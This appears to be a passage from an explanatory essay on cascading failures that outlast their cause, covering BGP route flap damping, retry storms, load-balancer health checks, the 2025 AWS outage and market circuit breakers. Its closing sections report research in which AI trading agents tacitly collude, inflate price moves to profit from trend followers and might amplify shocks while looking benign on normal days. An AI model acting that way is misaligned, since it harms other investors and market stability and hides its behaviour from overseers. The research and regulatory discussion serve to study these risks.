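Path exploration explains only part of the delay. In *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 routers in which one link failed and recovered a minute later. The failure and recovery produced several hundred updates and led routers to suppress routes on about 275 links, although the router next to the faulty link suppressed none.

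The updates stopped after two minutes, and the network was quiet for the next 24 minutes. Then the first penalty scores fell below the reuse limit, and routers began using the suppressed routes again and announcing them to their neighbours. The neighbours counted each announcement as another flap and extended their own suppression. The last update came almost 86 minutes after the simulation began. Zhang and colleagues attribute only about 30% of the delay to path exploration and the rest to the penalties that these announcements triggered.

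Damping worked as intended when the link failed and recovered five times or more. The router beside the link then suppressed the route for longer than any other router, so by the time it announced the route again, the others had no suppressed routes left to release. Damping handled the persistent faults that engineers had designed it for, but did the most harm after a fault that had already ended.

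These simulations assumed that every router used damping and preferred the shortest path. In practice, commercial agreements rule out many paths. When Zhang and colleagues added such restrictions, far fewer routers suppressed routes by mistake, but those that did still waited much longer than intended. The effect had also appeared outside simulations. In 1998 a network engineer reported that a single withdrawal and re-announcement in Europe had triggered suppression in North America.

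RIPE, a forum for network operators, later warned that common, simple damping settings could do more harm than good. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found damping in at least 9% of the networks they measured, mostly with outdated default settings. Many engineers had assumed that operators switched it off after RIPE's warning.

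### Attaching the cause to every message

Mao and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called selective damping. During path exploration, each new path is usually worse than the last, so a router can avoid adding penalty points for a run of steadily worsening paths. The router is inferring the cause from a pattern, as do the methods that classify price jumps by their shape. Zhang and colleagues point out that selective damping misses some path exploration and does not address the penalties for recovery.

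With *root cause notification*, the router that first detects a change labels its update with its own identity and a sequence number. Every router that changes its route in response copies this label into its own updates. A damper can then keep a list of recent labels and add points only for a label it has not seen before. In the example above, all four of router 5's updates would carry the same label, so X would count one fault. A route that comes back after suppression carries an old label, so it adds no points. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the delays then closely matched those the damping rules were meant to produce.

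The labels can also prevent most of the path exploration. *BGP-RCN* (Pei, Azuma and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which each path lists a sequence number for every network along it. Suppose a router has a backup path that lists network 2 with number 0, and it receives an update that lists network 2 with number 1. The backup path must be out of date, so the router discards it without trying it. With this method, routers in a simulated Internet of 110 networks took 1.3 seconds instead of 715.3 to recognise that a destination was unreachable, and sent 926 updates instead of 30,483.

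The method works even if some routers do not support it. If an update arrives without a label, the first router that supports the method lists itself as the cause, which is slightly wrong but still lets others discard many bad paths. A more serious weakness is that an attacker who controls one router could announce a false failure with a high sequence number, and routers everywhere would drop a working path. Pei and colleagues suggest using timestamps and cryptography to protect against this.

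Adoption has been slow. Engineers from Cisco, Juniper and AT&T proposed a standard in *Root cause notification to solve BGP path hunting* (Patel, Appanna and colleagues, 2010). The draft standard *BGP Failure Propagation* (2026) still described invalid routes spreading after a failure as a major source of instability, and again proposed sending authenticated information about the failure, along with a marker of how fresh each route is.

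Financial markets have nothing like this. An exchange publishes the price and size of an order but not the motive for it, which traders have good reason to hide or lie about. Many could not name a single motive anyway. A routing update normally has one trigger, whereas a fund may sell because of a headline, a falling price and a client's withdrawal together. It is also unclear which label a trading program should copy. A router responds to a particular message from a neighbour, but a trading program often responds to a price, which combines the orders of thousands of traders.

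### Overloads that outlast their cause

Cloud services have a similar problem with retries. When a program gets no answer from a server in time, it usually sends the request again. This is sensible if the network lost one message, but if the server is overloaded, every retry adds to the load.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 new ones, and each client tries up to three times. A brief fault makes nearly every request fail, so the load rises towards 2,100 a second. When the fault ends, the service regains its full capacity but now has more than twice as many requests as it can handle. If it spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, almost nobody gets a useful answer and the retries continue. In this simple model, the service recovers only if new requests fall below about 333 a second, a third of its capacity.

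Bronson and colleagues named this kind of breakdown a *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). The system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone because its own reactions keep the load high. In the example, the service is stable below 333 new requests a second, meaning it recovers from any temporary overload. Between 333 and 1,000 it is vulnerable and works normally only until something disturbs it.

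Operators often run services in the vulnerable range because it's cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

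Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fitted the description, including at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden software bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved surges in demand. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. These proportions may not hold for failures in general, because companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents, and some reports were too vague to classify with confidence.

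In a metastable failure, the overload can continue after the real event that triggered it is over. An agent that correctly identifies that event and fixes its cause will still not end the overload. In over 55% of the incidents, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by rejecting some requests. An agent can recognise that this is necessary by comparing new requests with total requests. If new requests are at their usual level and total requests are three times as high, retries account for the difference. This comparison requires clients to mark their retries, which is a simple form of root cause notification.

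Engineers can also try to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining mathematical models of queues with simulators and emulated services.

### When too many servers seem to fail at once

A large website normally runs on many servers behind a *load balancer*, which shares out the requests. The load balancer regularly sends each server a test message, called a health check, and stops using any server that doesn't respond properly. The remaining servers then each receive more requests. If that overloads them, they start to fail their own checks, and the load balancer can end up removing every server in turn.

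Many systems therefore ignore health checks when too many servers fail them. Envoy, a widely used program for directing traffic between services, has a "panic threshold" of 50% by default, according to Envoy's *Panic threshold*. When fewer than half of the servers appear available, Envoy sends requests to all of them, including those that failed their checks. Route 53, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for directing users to the right network address, treats every address as healthy if all of them appear unhealthy, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems*.

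When several servers fail their health checks at once, the failures are often better evidence of a shared cause than of separate breakdowns. Suppose each of ten servers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in a given minute. The chance that exactly six break down in the same minute is about 2 in 10 quadrillion. A fault in the health checks that occurs once a year has a chance of about 1 in 500,000 in any given minute, which makes it billions of times more likely than six separate breakdowns.

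The servers might also have failed together for a real reason, such as a power cut or a bad software update. The rule treats this the same way as a faulty check, which is usually fine. If the remaining servers can't carry the load alone, sending some requests to dead servers does little harm, and some of the supposedly dead ones may still work. Where a service tends to fail completely or not at all, operators can configure Envoy to send no requests during a panic, which gives the servers a chance to recover.

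The threshold should depend on spare capacity. If ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, a load of 600 needs at least six of them. With Envoy's default setting, if only five servers passed their health checks, the load balancer would still send all requests to those five, and each would receive 120 a second. A threshold of 60% would suit this service better.

Route 53 also gives successful checks more weight than failed ones. AWS runs health checkers in several parts of the world, and their results may conflict during a large network disruption. Route 53 then considers a server healthy even if only some of the checkers it can reach report that the server is working. This makes sense because a successful check shows that the server answered, while a failed one may be due to a problem anywhere between the checker and the server.

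### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in which a real fault came first, then a metastable failure, then false alarms. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the Northern Virginia region. Several copies of a program were updating the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One copy, which was running unusually late, had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use. When it finally applied the list, it overwrote a more recent one that another copy had installed in the meantime. The second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

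Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25. Meanwhile, the system that manages the physical servers had lost its leases on many of them. A lease is a temporary registration that the system must renew regularly, and without one the system can't start new virtual machines on that server. There were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 a.m., its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system to clear the queues, and by 5:28 the system had recovered all the leases.

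New virtual machines could start again, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. The health-check system brought new machines into service before their settings had arrived, so checks failed on servers that were working normally. The results alternated between failure and success, and the load balancers kept removing servers and putting them back. The extra load slowed the health-check system, and its delays triggered an automatic response that took capacity in whole data-centre zones out of service. This left some applications with too few servers for their traffic.

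AWS's monitoring detected the failed checks at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal of servers that failed the checks, which brought all the healthy servers back and ended the connection errors. Network settings did not arrive on time again until an hour later.

Route 53's rule of last resort applies only when everything looks unhealthy, so it doesn't protect against a partial loss like this one. The alternating results gave agents a better reason to suspect the checks, because a broken server rarely recovers and fails again every few minutes, and many servers are even less likely to do so together. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks, which reduces the damage from false alarms even when nobody recognises them as false.

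### Data centres leaving the grid

Power grids have had a similar miscount. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed an event that occurred in Virginia on 10 July 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic switches disconnected the line and reconnected it several times to test whether the fault had cleared, because many faults, such as lightning strikes, last only a moment. This one was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. The short circuits caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

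Data centres' backup power supplies can easily cover a dip that short, but many data centres also count the dips. NERC describes a typical setting under which three dips within a minute make the data centre switch to its own power until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, which its operators had not expected. A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. The rise was manageable this time, but a larger loss could damage equipment or make generators disconnect.

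The data centres' counters made the same error as route flap damping. They counted six dips from one broken part as repeated faults, though most of the dips came from another automatic system's attempts to restore service. The rule was still reasonable for a single data centre, because repeated dips can wear out its equipment whatever their cause, and disconnecting one site hardly affects the grid. The danger came from many data centres applying similar rules to the same dips. Better diagnosis at each site would have helped only if it had also led the sites to stay connected.

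### Can LLM agents find the first fault?

Without root cause labels, engineers have to work backwards from the alarms. They usually start with a map of which services depend on which others and look for a failing service whose own dependencies are healthy. During the Amazon outage, alarms from call centres, data warehouses and customer support all led back to DynamoDB. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to identify the faulty addresses.

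*OpenRCA*, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether language models can do this work. It contains 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs, performance measurements and records of requests passing between services. For each failure, the model has to identify one or more of the component that failed first, when it failed and why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, solved 11.34% of the cases, even with a purpose-built agent program that let it write and run code to analyse the data. The models tested date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the score does not show what current models can do.

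An agent with a higher score might still be unable to manage a live incident. A benchmark with one correct cause per failure suits faults that spread from a single component. At 7 a.m. on the day of the Amazon outage, an agent that named DynamoDB's missing addresses would have correctly identified the first fault, but engineers had repaired it more than four hours earlier. The useful answer then was that the health checks were unreliable. An agent therefore needs to report both what started a disturbance and what is keeping it going.

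### Which remedies carry over to markets

A trading firm can adopt several of these methods without anyone's permission. The simplest is to count causes instead of signals. If a program has already reacted to a fall in one futures contract, it should not treat the resulting falls in related funds and shares as new evidence. A firm with many programs can also label each of its orders with whatever triggered it, so that its programs do not treat each other's selling as news. The labels would not reveal anything about other firms, but they would remove one source of double counting.

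Limits on speed carry over too. A firm can cap how much its programs sell or withdraw in a given time, as AWS now does with its load balancers. It can also make its programs wait a random interval before resuming after a disturbance, so they don't all return at once and set off another round of reactions.

The health-check rule is much harder to apply to markets. A load balancer can treat its servers as healthy because the same operator owns all of them, and sending a request to a dead server does little harm. A trader who assumes that a market-wide fall is a false alarm may lose a great deal of money if a default has occurred. The trader bears that loss, while much of the benefit of continuing to buy goes to everyone else. Data centres have the same incentive to protect themselves, so the grid needs common rules about staying connected through brief dips.

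Labeling root causes across firms would also require a common operator. An exchange knows which account sent each order, so it could at least publish how much of the recent volume came from fast traders trading with each other. With that figure, the mutual fund's program in May 2010 could have excluded those trades from the volume it used to pace its sales. But an exchange has records only for its own market, and the crash spread from a futures exchange in Chicago to shares on many other exchanges. Someone would have to combine the exchanges' records within seconds to trace such a cascade as it happened.

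## Choosing an action before the cause is known

An agent in a falling market has to act long before anyone could combine the exchanges' records. It can sell all or part of its holding, wait for more evidence, or withdraw its orders and stop trading. The best choice depends on how likely it is that a real event caused the fall and on what each mistake would cost.

### How sure an agent needs to be

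Take a share that traded at 100 and has just dropped to 95. If the company has defaulted, the share is worth 87, so an agent that holds will lose another 8% of the original price. If nothing has happened, the price will return to 100, and an agent that sells now will lose 5% by missing the recovery. With p as the probability of a real event, the agent should sell if

p × loss from holding > (1 − p) × loss from selling

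Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > loss from selling / (loss from holding + loss from selling) = 5 / (8 + 5) ≈ 38%

In the earlier example, fifty sellers whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 raised the probability of a real event to only 4.3%. At that probability, the expected loss is 0.34% from holding and 4.8% from selling, so the agent should hold. Suppose an independent source then confirms the default, with a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds rise from 0.045 to 0.90, a probability of about 47%. The expected loss is now 3.79% from holding and 2.63% from selling, so the agent should sell, even though the default is still slightly more likely to be false than true. If the confirmation had a likelihood ratio below about 14, the agent should still hold.

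The threshold is also the probability that the price implies. The share would be worth 95, which is 5/13 of the way from 100 to 87, if the chance of a default were 38%. The agent can expect to gain from selling only if it thinks a default is more likely than that. If the price falls to 90 while the agent deliberates, the threshold rises to 10/13, or 77%. An agent whose estimate is still 47% should hold at that price, although it should have sold at 95.

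The agent also has to estimate the losses, and an error there can matter as much as an error in the probability. If a default would cut the share price to 75, the threshold at a price of 95 is only 20%.

The same formula gives a market maker a much lower threshold for stopping. If it withdraws its bids, it gives up only a small profit, say 0.1%, but if it stays, it risks buying just before a fall of 8%. Its threshold is therefore 0.1/8.1, or about 1.2%. At a probability of 4.3%, the market maker should withdraw even though the shareholder should hold. This helps explain why so many market makers withdrew in 2010 without knowing of any event, and why a crash can deepen even when every agent estimates the odds correctly.

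### Selling part of a holding

The calculation so far assumes that the agent can sell at the current price, but a large sale lowers the price as it proceeds. If selling the whole holding lowers the average sale price by 1%, the agent loses that 1% whether or not the event is real. The threshold becomes (5 + 1)/13, or 46%, and an estimate of 47% barely justifies the sale. If the cost is 2%, the threshold rises to 54%, which is above the estimate, so the agent should not sell everything.

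It may still gain by selling some. Under the square-root rule for price impact, a smaller sale costs less per share. Let g be the expected gain from selling before impact, here about 1.15%, and c the average cost of selling the whole holding. If the agent sells a fraction f, its expected gain is

gain = g × f − c × f × √f

The gain is largest when f = (2g / 3c)², capped at 1. With c at 1%, the agent should sell about 59% of its holding, and with c at 2%, about 15%. Without price impact, an agent that cares only about its average result should sell everything or nothing. An agent that could not survive a large loss has another reason to sell only part of its holding.

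### When to stop gathering evidence

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on weapons testing in the United States during the Second World War, devised a rule for deciding when evidence is sufficient. In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive independent observations and stops once the product crosses an upper or a lower limit:

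upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing a real event. With both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. The observer concludes that the event is real at the upper limit and that it isn't at the lower one, and keeps watching in between.

Suppose each observation points to a real event 60% of the time if there was one and 40% of the time if there wasn't. Each observation then multiplies or divides the product by 1.5. The test ends when one kind of observation is eight ahead of the other, which takes 37 observations on average. A test with a fixed number of observations would need about 65 for error rates of 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates as Wald's test needs fewer observations on average.

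But the observations must be independent. Sales by agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as at most two independent sales, however many there are, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2.25. An agent that watched only those sales could not justifiably reach 19, however long it waited. It would need another kind of evidence, such as a court filing.

Error rates of 5% can also be the wrong target. If only 2% of sudden falls have a real cause, then among 1,000 falls the test would correctly flag 19 and falsely flag 49. The chance that an alarm is real would be 28%, below the 38% needed to sell. An agent that starts at 2% needs a likelihood ratio of about 31 to reach that threshold, so it should calculate its upper limit from the threshold.

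Waiting can also lose money. Suppose an agent estimates a 47% chance that an event is real and knows that a conclusive answer is coming, as it was when reporters at the White House could check the false tweet of 2013. If the event is false, the agent will hold and lose nothing. If it is real, the agent will sell at the new price. If the price would fall another 2% in the meantime, waiting has an expected loss of 0.47 × 2%, or about 0.95%, compared with 2.63% from selling at once. Waiting is better as long as that further fall is less than about 5.6%.

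At the pace of the steepest part of the 2010 crash, the price would take about four minutes to fall that far. In 2013 the denial came after five minutes, when the market had fallen by only about 1%. But when a drug trial fails, the price may drop the full amount at once, so an agent that waits for certainty gains almost nothing by selling afterwards. An agent that would hold anyway, such as one with an estimate of 4.3%, has no reason to stop looking for evidence.

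### Price bands for single shares

Exchanges, brokers and trading firms also have automatic limits that work without anyone knowing the cause. Some of these limits trigger a *halt*, which temporarily stops trading.

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down, which began as a trial in 2012 and became permanent in 2019. The bands lie a set percentage above and below a reference price, the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day the percentage is 5% for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others. During that time, a large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

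If the best ask falls to the lower band, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel all the offers at that price. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five. The band alone blocks stray trades, such as the sales of Accenture at one cent in 2010. According to an SEC notice in the Federal Register (2013), the pauses are meant to accommodate "more fundamental price moves" rather than mistaken trades or brief shortages of buyers.

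Because the reference price follows the market, only fast moves reach the bands. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute trades about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never reaches a 5% band. Even a share that fell as quickly as the E-mini did in 2010 would probably have stayed within the band. The bands work better for a cascade or a large sale in a single share than for a slower fall across the market.

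Price bands can also limit the damage from a false report. If a 5% band had applied to United Airlines in 2008, sales would have stopped at about $11.26 instead of $3.00. But even an extended pause would have ended before Bloomberg carried the airline's denial, 19 minutes after the plunge began, so traders would have had to use the pause to check the story themselves.

### Halts for the whole market

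A market-wide halt depends on how far an index has fallen since the previous day's close. In the United States, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. A halt gives traders time to check reports and find money to buy shares, which helps most when the fall comes from a false report or a cascade. If the fall comes from true news, the halt delays a necessary adjustment. The false tweet of 2013 moved the index by less than 1%, far too little to trigger a halt.

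### Broker limits and kill functions

According to SEC staff, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject individual orders with an unreasonable price or size. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), brokers should also set finer limits by sector or security where appropriate.

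Among sales made without news, these controls suit those caused by a faulty program. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to a legal note on Mondaq, Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. A broker limit would do little about a large but affordable sale that a program splits into small orders, as the mutual fund's program did in 2010. It would not detect a cascade either, because every order in a cascade can be within its own firm's limits.

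The limits also work only if firms set them sensibly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failings that include unreasonable capital limits for trading desks and price checks that leave out certain types of order.

Article 12 of the European Union's RTS 6, a set of technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires each firm to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it connects to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls the function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

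Trading venues have their own kill function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its handbook, requires venues to use it when a member cannot delete its own orders, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after a suspension.

A person or another program has to decide when to use a kill function, because the function itself measures nothing. It is a good remedy for a firm's own faulty program, but it cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so the firm keeps any position from completed trades. If many firms cancel their bids at once, the market loses its buyers, as it did in 2010.

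| Rule | What it measures | Causes it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band and pause | A share's distance from its five-minute average price | A cascade, a large sale or a false report in one share | Misses slower falls |
| Market-wide halt | An index's fall since the previous close | A false report or a cascade across the market | Delays the response to true news |
| Broker limit | The price and size of an order, and a customer's total exposure | A sale without news by a faulty program | Covers one broker's orders at a time |
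| Kill function | Nothing | A sale without news by a firm's own faulty program | Can remove buyers when the market needs them |

### Do halts cause the falls they are meant to stop?

Investors cannot adjust their holdings during a trading halt, so as a halt becomes more likely, some may sell early to reduce their risk. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a halt rule, or circuit breaker, with an otherwise identical market that does not. In the model, as a halt becomes more likely, volatility and trading surge, large falls become more common than large rises, and the market becomes more likely to reach the trigger, which economists call the *magnet effect*. The paper also reports market data that support the model's predictions.

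China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit. Under its new rule, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On both 4 and 7 January the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to higher volatility and speculation.

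Two days cannot show how far the market would have fallen without the rule, and the small gap between China's two triggers probably made the rush worse. Other evidence on the magnet effect is also limited. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, on one measure, the pull towards individual shares' upper price limits grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of a market-wide trigger, but the paper covers only a small group of shares during one market collapse.

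Defenders of halts can reply that a better trigger would reduce the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds the effect in its own model, but it is weaker when the halt depends on volatility instead of a fixed price. Such a rule would still stop trading after true news, which also raises volatility. A magnet effect also does not mean that a halt does more harm than good. An earlier abstract of Chen and colleagues' study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), says that a halt's overall effect on investors can be positive or negative. The effect depends on whether they trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or out of irrational speculation.

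Hui Chen put the objection more simply to MIT Sloan, asking whether a market needed such frequent pauses during "a major fundamental shock". This is a fair criticism of repeated halts after true news, but it is weaker in the first minutes of a fall, when nobody yet knows whether the news is true. The case against halts is strongest for market-wide triggers set at fixed levels close together, and it does not justify abandoning price bands for single shares.

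When the market is close to triggering a trading halt, an agent should treat other agents' sales as weaker evidence of a real event, because some may be selling only out of fear of the halt. Suppose that fear raises the chance of a sale from 60% to 65% if there was a real event and from 40% to 55% if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio of a sale then falls from 1.5 to about 1.2.

### A market-wide breaker for AI agents

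Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed such measures in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If AI agents responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets were under stress.

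The Bank was already running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, to learn which features of AI agents lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails, modelled on today's halts and kill functions, to restrict or suspend all trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown".

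Breeden described the guardrails as a question for research, and The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) rightly noted that she proposed no specific rules. Seers (2026) instead reported the guardrails as one of several measures under consideration.

A breaker for faulty AI models would be harder to design than an ordinary halt. A fall in the index triggers an ordinary halt, whatever the cause, but a breaker that applied only when AI agents were at fault would need a diagnosis within seconds. The algorithm records that RTS 6 requires would help show which programs were selling, but not whether they were responding to a real event. A breaker that stopped all AI agents during any sharp fall would not need a diagnosis, but it would also stop the agents that were buying.

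Officials have continued to raise the issue since June. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September. On 12 November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents could also collude and make it harder to find buyers and sellers.

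Autonomous trading is still limited at UK financial firms, according to a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) gives the survey's figures for AI agents of all kinds. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

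The Financial Policy Committee said in November that AI agents still had a limited role in the most important parts of the financial system, and that safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, has set out 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, which cover management oversight, testing and incident handling. Business Quarter reports that the Bank contributed to them. None of these steps creates a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for AI agents. The Bank is still studying simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

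## Why agents may feed a cascade they have recognised

Under the threshold worked out earlier, an agent that is sure a fall is only a cascade should hold its shares, because the price will recover. But if it expects the price to drop from 95 to 90 first, it can do better by selling at 95 and buying back at 90, and its sale deepens the fall. Other agents have to sell regardless of what they think caused the fall. Markets may therefore not become calmer even if agents get better at recognising cascades.

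### Selling first and buying back

In 1990 the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann published a model in which speculators who learn good news early buy more than the news justifies. They do this because the price rise will attract trend followers, also called momentum traders, who will then buy from them at an inflated price.

Bad news works the same way in reverse. Suppose speculators learn, one period before everyone else, that a share's value has fallen by v dollars. In the next period, trend followers sell β shares for every dollar the price has already dropped. All other traders, including the speculators, together buy α shares for every dollar the price is below value. The speculators compete to sell early, so the price drops at once to the level where these later sales and purchases will balance:

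β × fall = α × (fall − v)

fall = v × α / (α − β)

If α is three times β, news that lowers the asset's value by $6 lowers its price by $9. The speculators sell before the news is public, then buy from the trend followers at $3 below value. Without the speculators, the price would fall by $6 when the news came out.

The result holds only if the trend followers react later than the speculators and the speculators will take only limited risk. If the speculators would buy any amount at a price slightly below value, α would be very large and the price would hardly overshoot. α must also be larger than β, since otherwise no price balances buying and selling.

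Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier (2003) explained why traders who know that an asset is overpriced may keep holding it. In their model, traders discover the overpricing at different times, and none of them knows how many others have noticed. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold. If the price is rising 1% a day faster than other investments and a crash would cut it by 20%, a trader can expect to gain by holding for another day as long as the chance of a crash that day is below about 5%.

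The same reasoning should apply to an agent that knows a falling price is already too low. If its own purchases can't stop the fall, it may wait until it expects others to buy too. It doesn't add to the selling, but the market lacks a buyer that knows the price is wrong. Agents wait only while they don't know what the others know, so a public announcement can end the waiting, as the White House's denial probably helped to do in 2013.

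Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen (2005) studied traders who know that a large rival has to sell. Suppose each contract sold lowers the price by one cent and each one bought raises it by the same amount. The price is $100, and a fund in trouble must sell 400 contracts. On its own, it would push the price down to $96. If an agent sells 100 contracts first, at an average of $99.50, the fund's sales then take the price from $99 to $95, and the agent buys its 100 contracts back at an average of $95.50. The agent earns $4 a contract, or $400 in all. The fund gets $400 less than it would have, and the price falls a dollar further before it recovers to $96.

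The agent's gain per contract is the number of contracts the fund still has to sell multiplied by the price impact of each one. The strategy is therefore most profitable early in a large forced sale, in a thin market, and when few rivals are trying it. The agent also needs to know that the fund must keep selling. If no forced sale follows, the agent buys back at the prices it sold for and loses only its trading costs. A seller has good reason to hide its position, which may partly explain why Société Générale disclosed its 2008 sales only afterwards.

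### AI speculators that plan ahead

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs can discover such strategies by themselves. Their programs use *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation and updates it after every trade.

In an earlier experiment, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) gave several such agents accurate information about an asset's value (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*). The agents learned to trade on it less aggressively than competition would force them to, which kept their joint profits high. When there was little random trading, they did this through a price trigger. If the price moved too far, a sign that one of them had traded more aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. When there was a lot of random trading, unlucky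 early losses led the agents to avoid aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. In both cases, prices reflected less of what the agents knew.

Those agents only reacted to past outcomes. In the follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), agents had a planning module that estimated how an action now would change the market they faced later. The simulated market had a few large informed speculators, investors who followed trends, and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to correct the price. When trend following was strong, the speculators learned to trade together, push the price above or below its value, and then unwind their positions at the trend followers' expense.

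*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, gives an example that begins with a real rise in an asset's value. AI speculators buy until the price is well above the new value, then sell until it converges on that value. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they did not communicate.

Cooperation is harder here than in the earlier experiment because, once the price is far from value, each speculator would do better to leave before the others. If the price never gets that far, the others have little profit to withhold as a punishment. According to Dou, the agents still cooperated by using a more elaborate set of price triggers.

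Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because the programs cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is a good answer to the worry that agents behave differently when watched, but a real market may still differ from the simulated one. Its trend followers might change their rules if they keep losing money, and its arbitrageurs might have more capital. The study is best read as evidence that agents can learn to amplify a price move when the market rewards it, but it doesn't show how often real markets reward it.

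### Hall's warnings

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024, Jonathan Hall made a similar argument without a simulation (Hall, 2024). He imagined two future trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades whenever the price differs. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do, so it sells even an asset that is already cheap if it predicts much more selling.

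Val loses money when the pattern of buying and selling shifts suddenly, but Flo can profit from such shifts. Hall worried that a program trained only to make money might learn that unstable markets offer its best opportunities, and so have a reason to amplify any shock. This might go unnoticed on a normal day, because the program would act on it only when a shock arrived.

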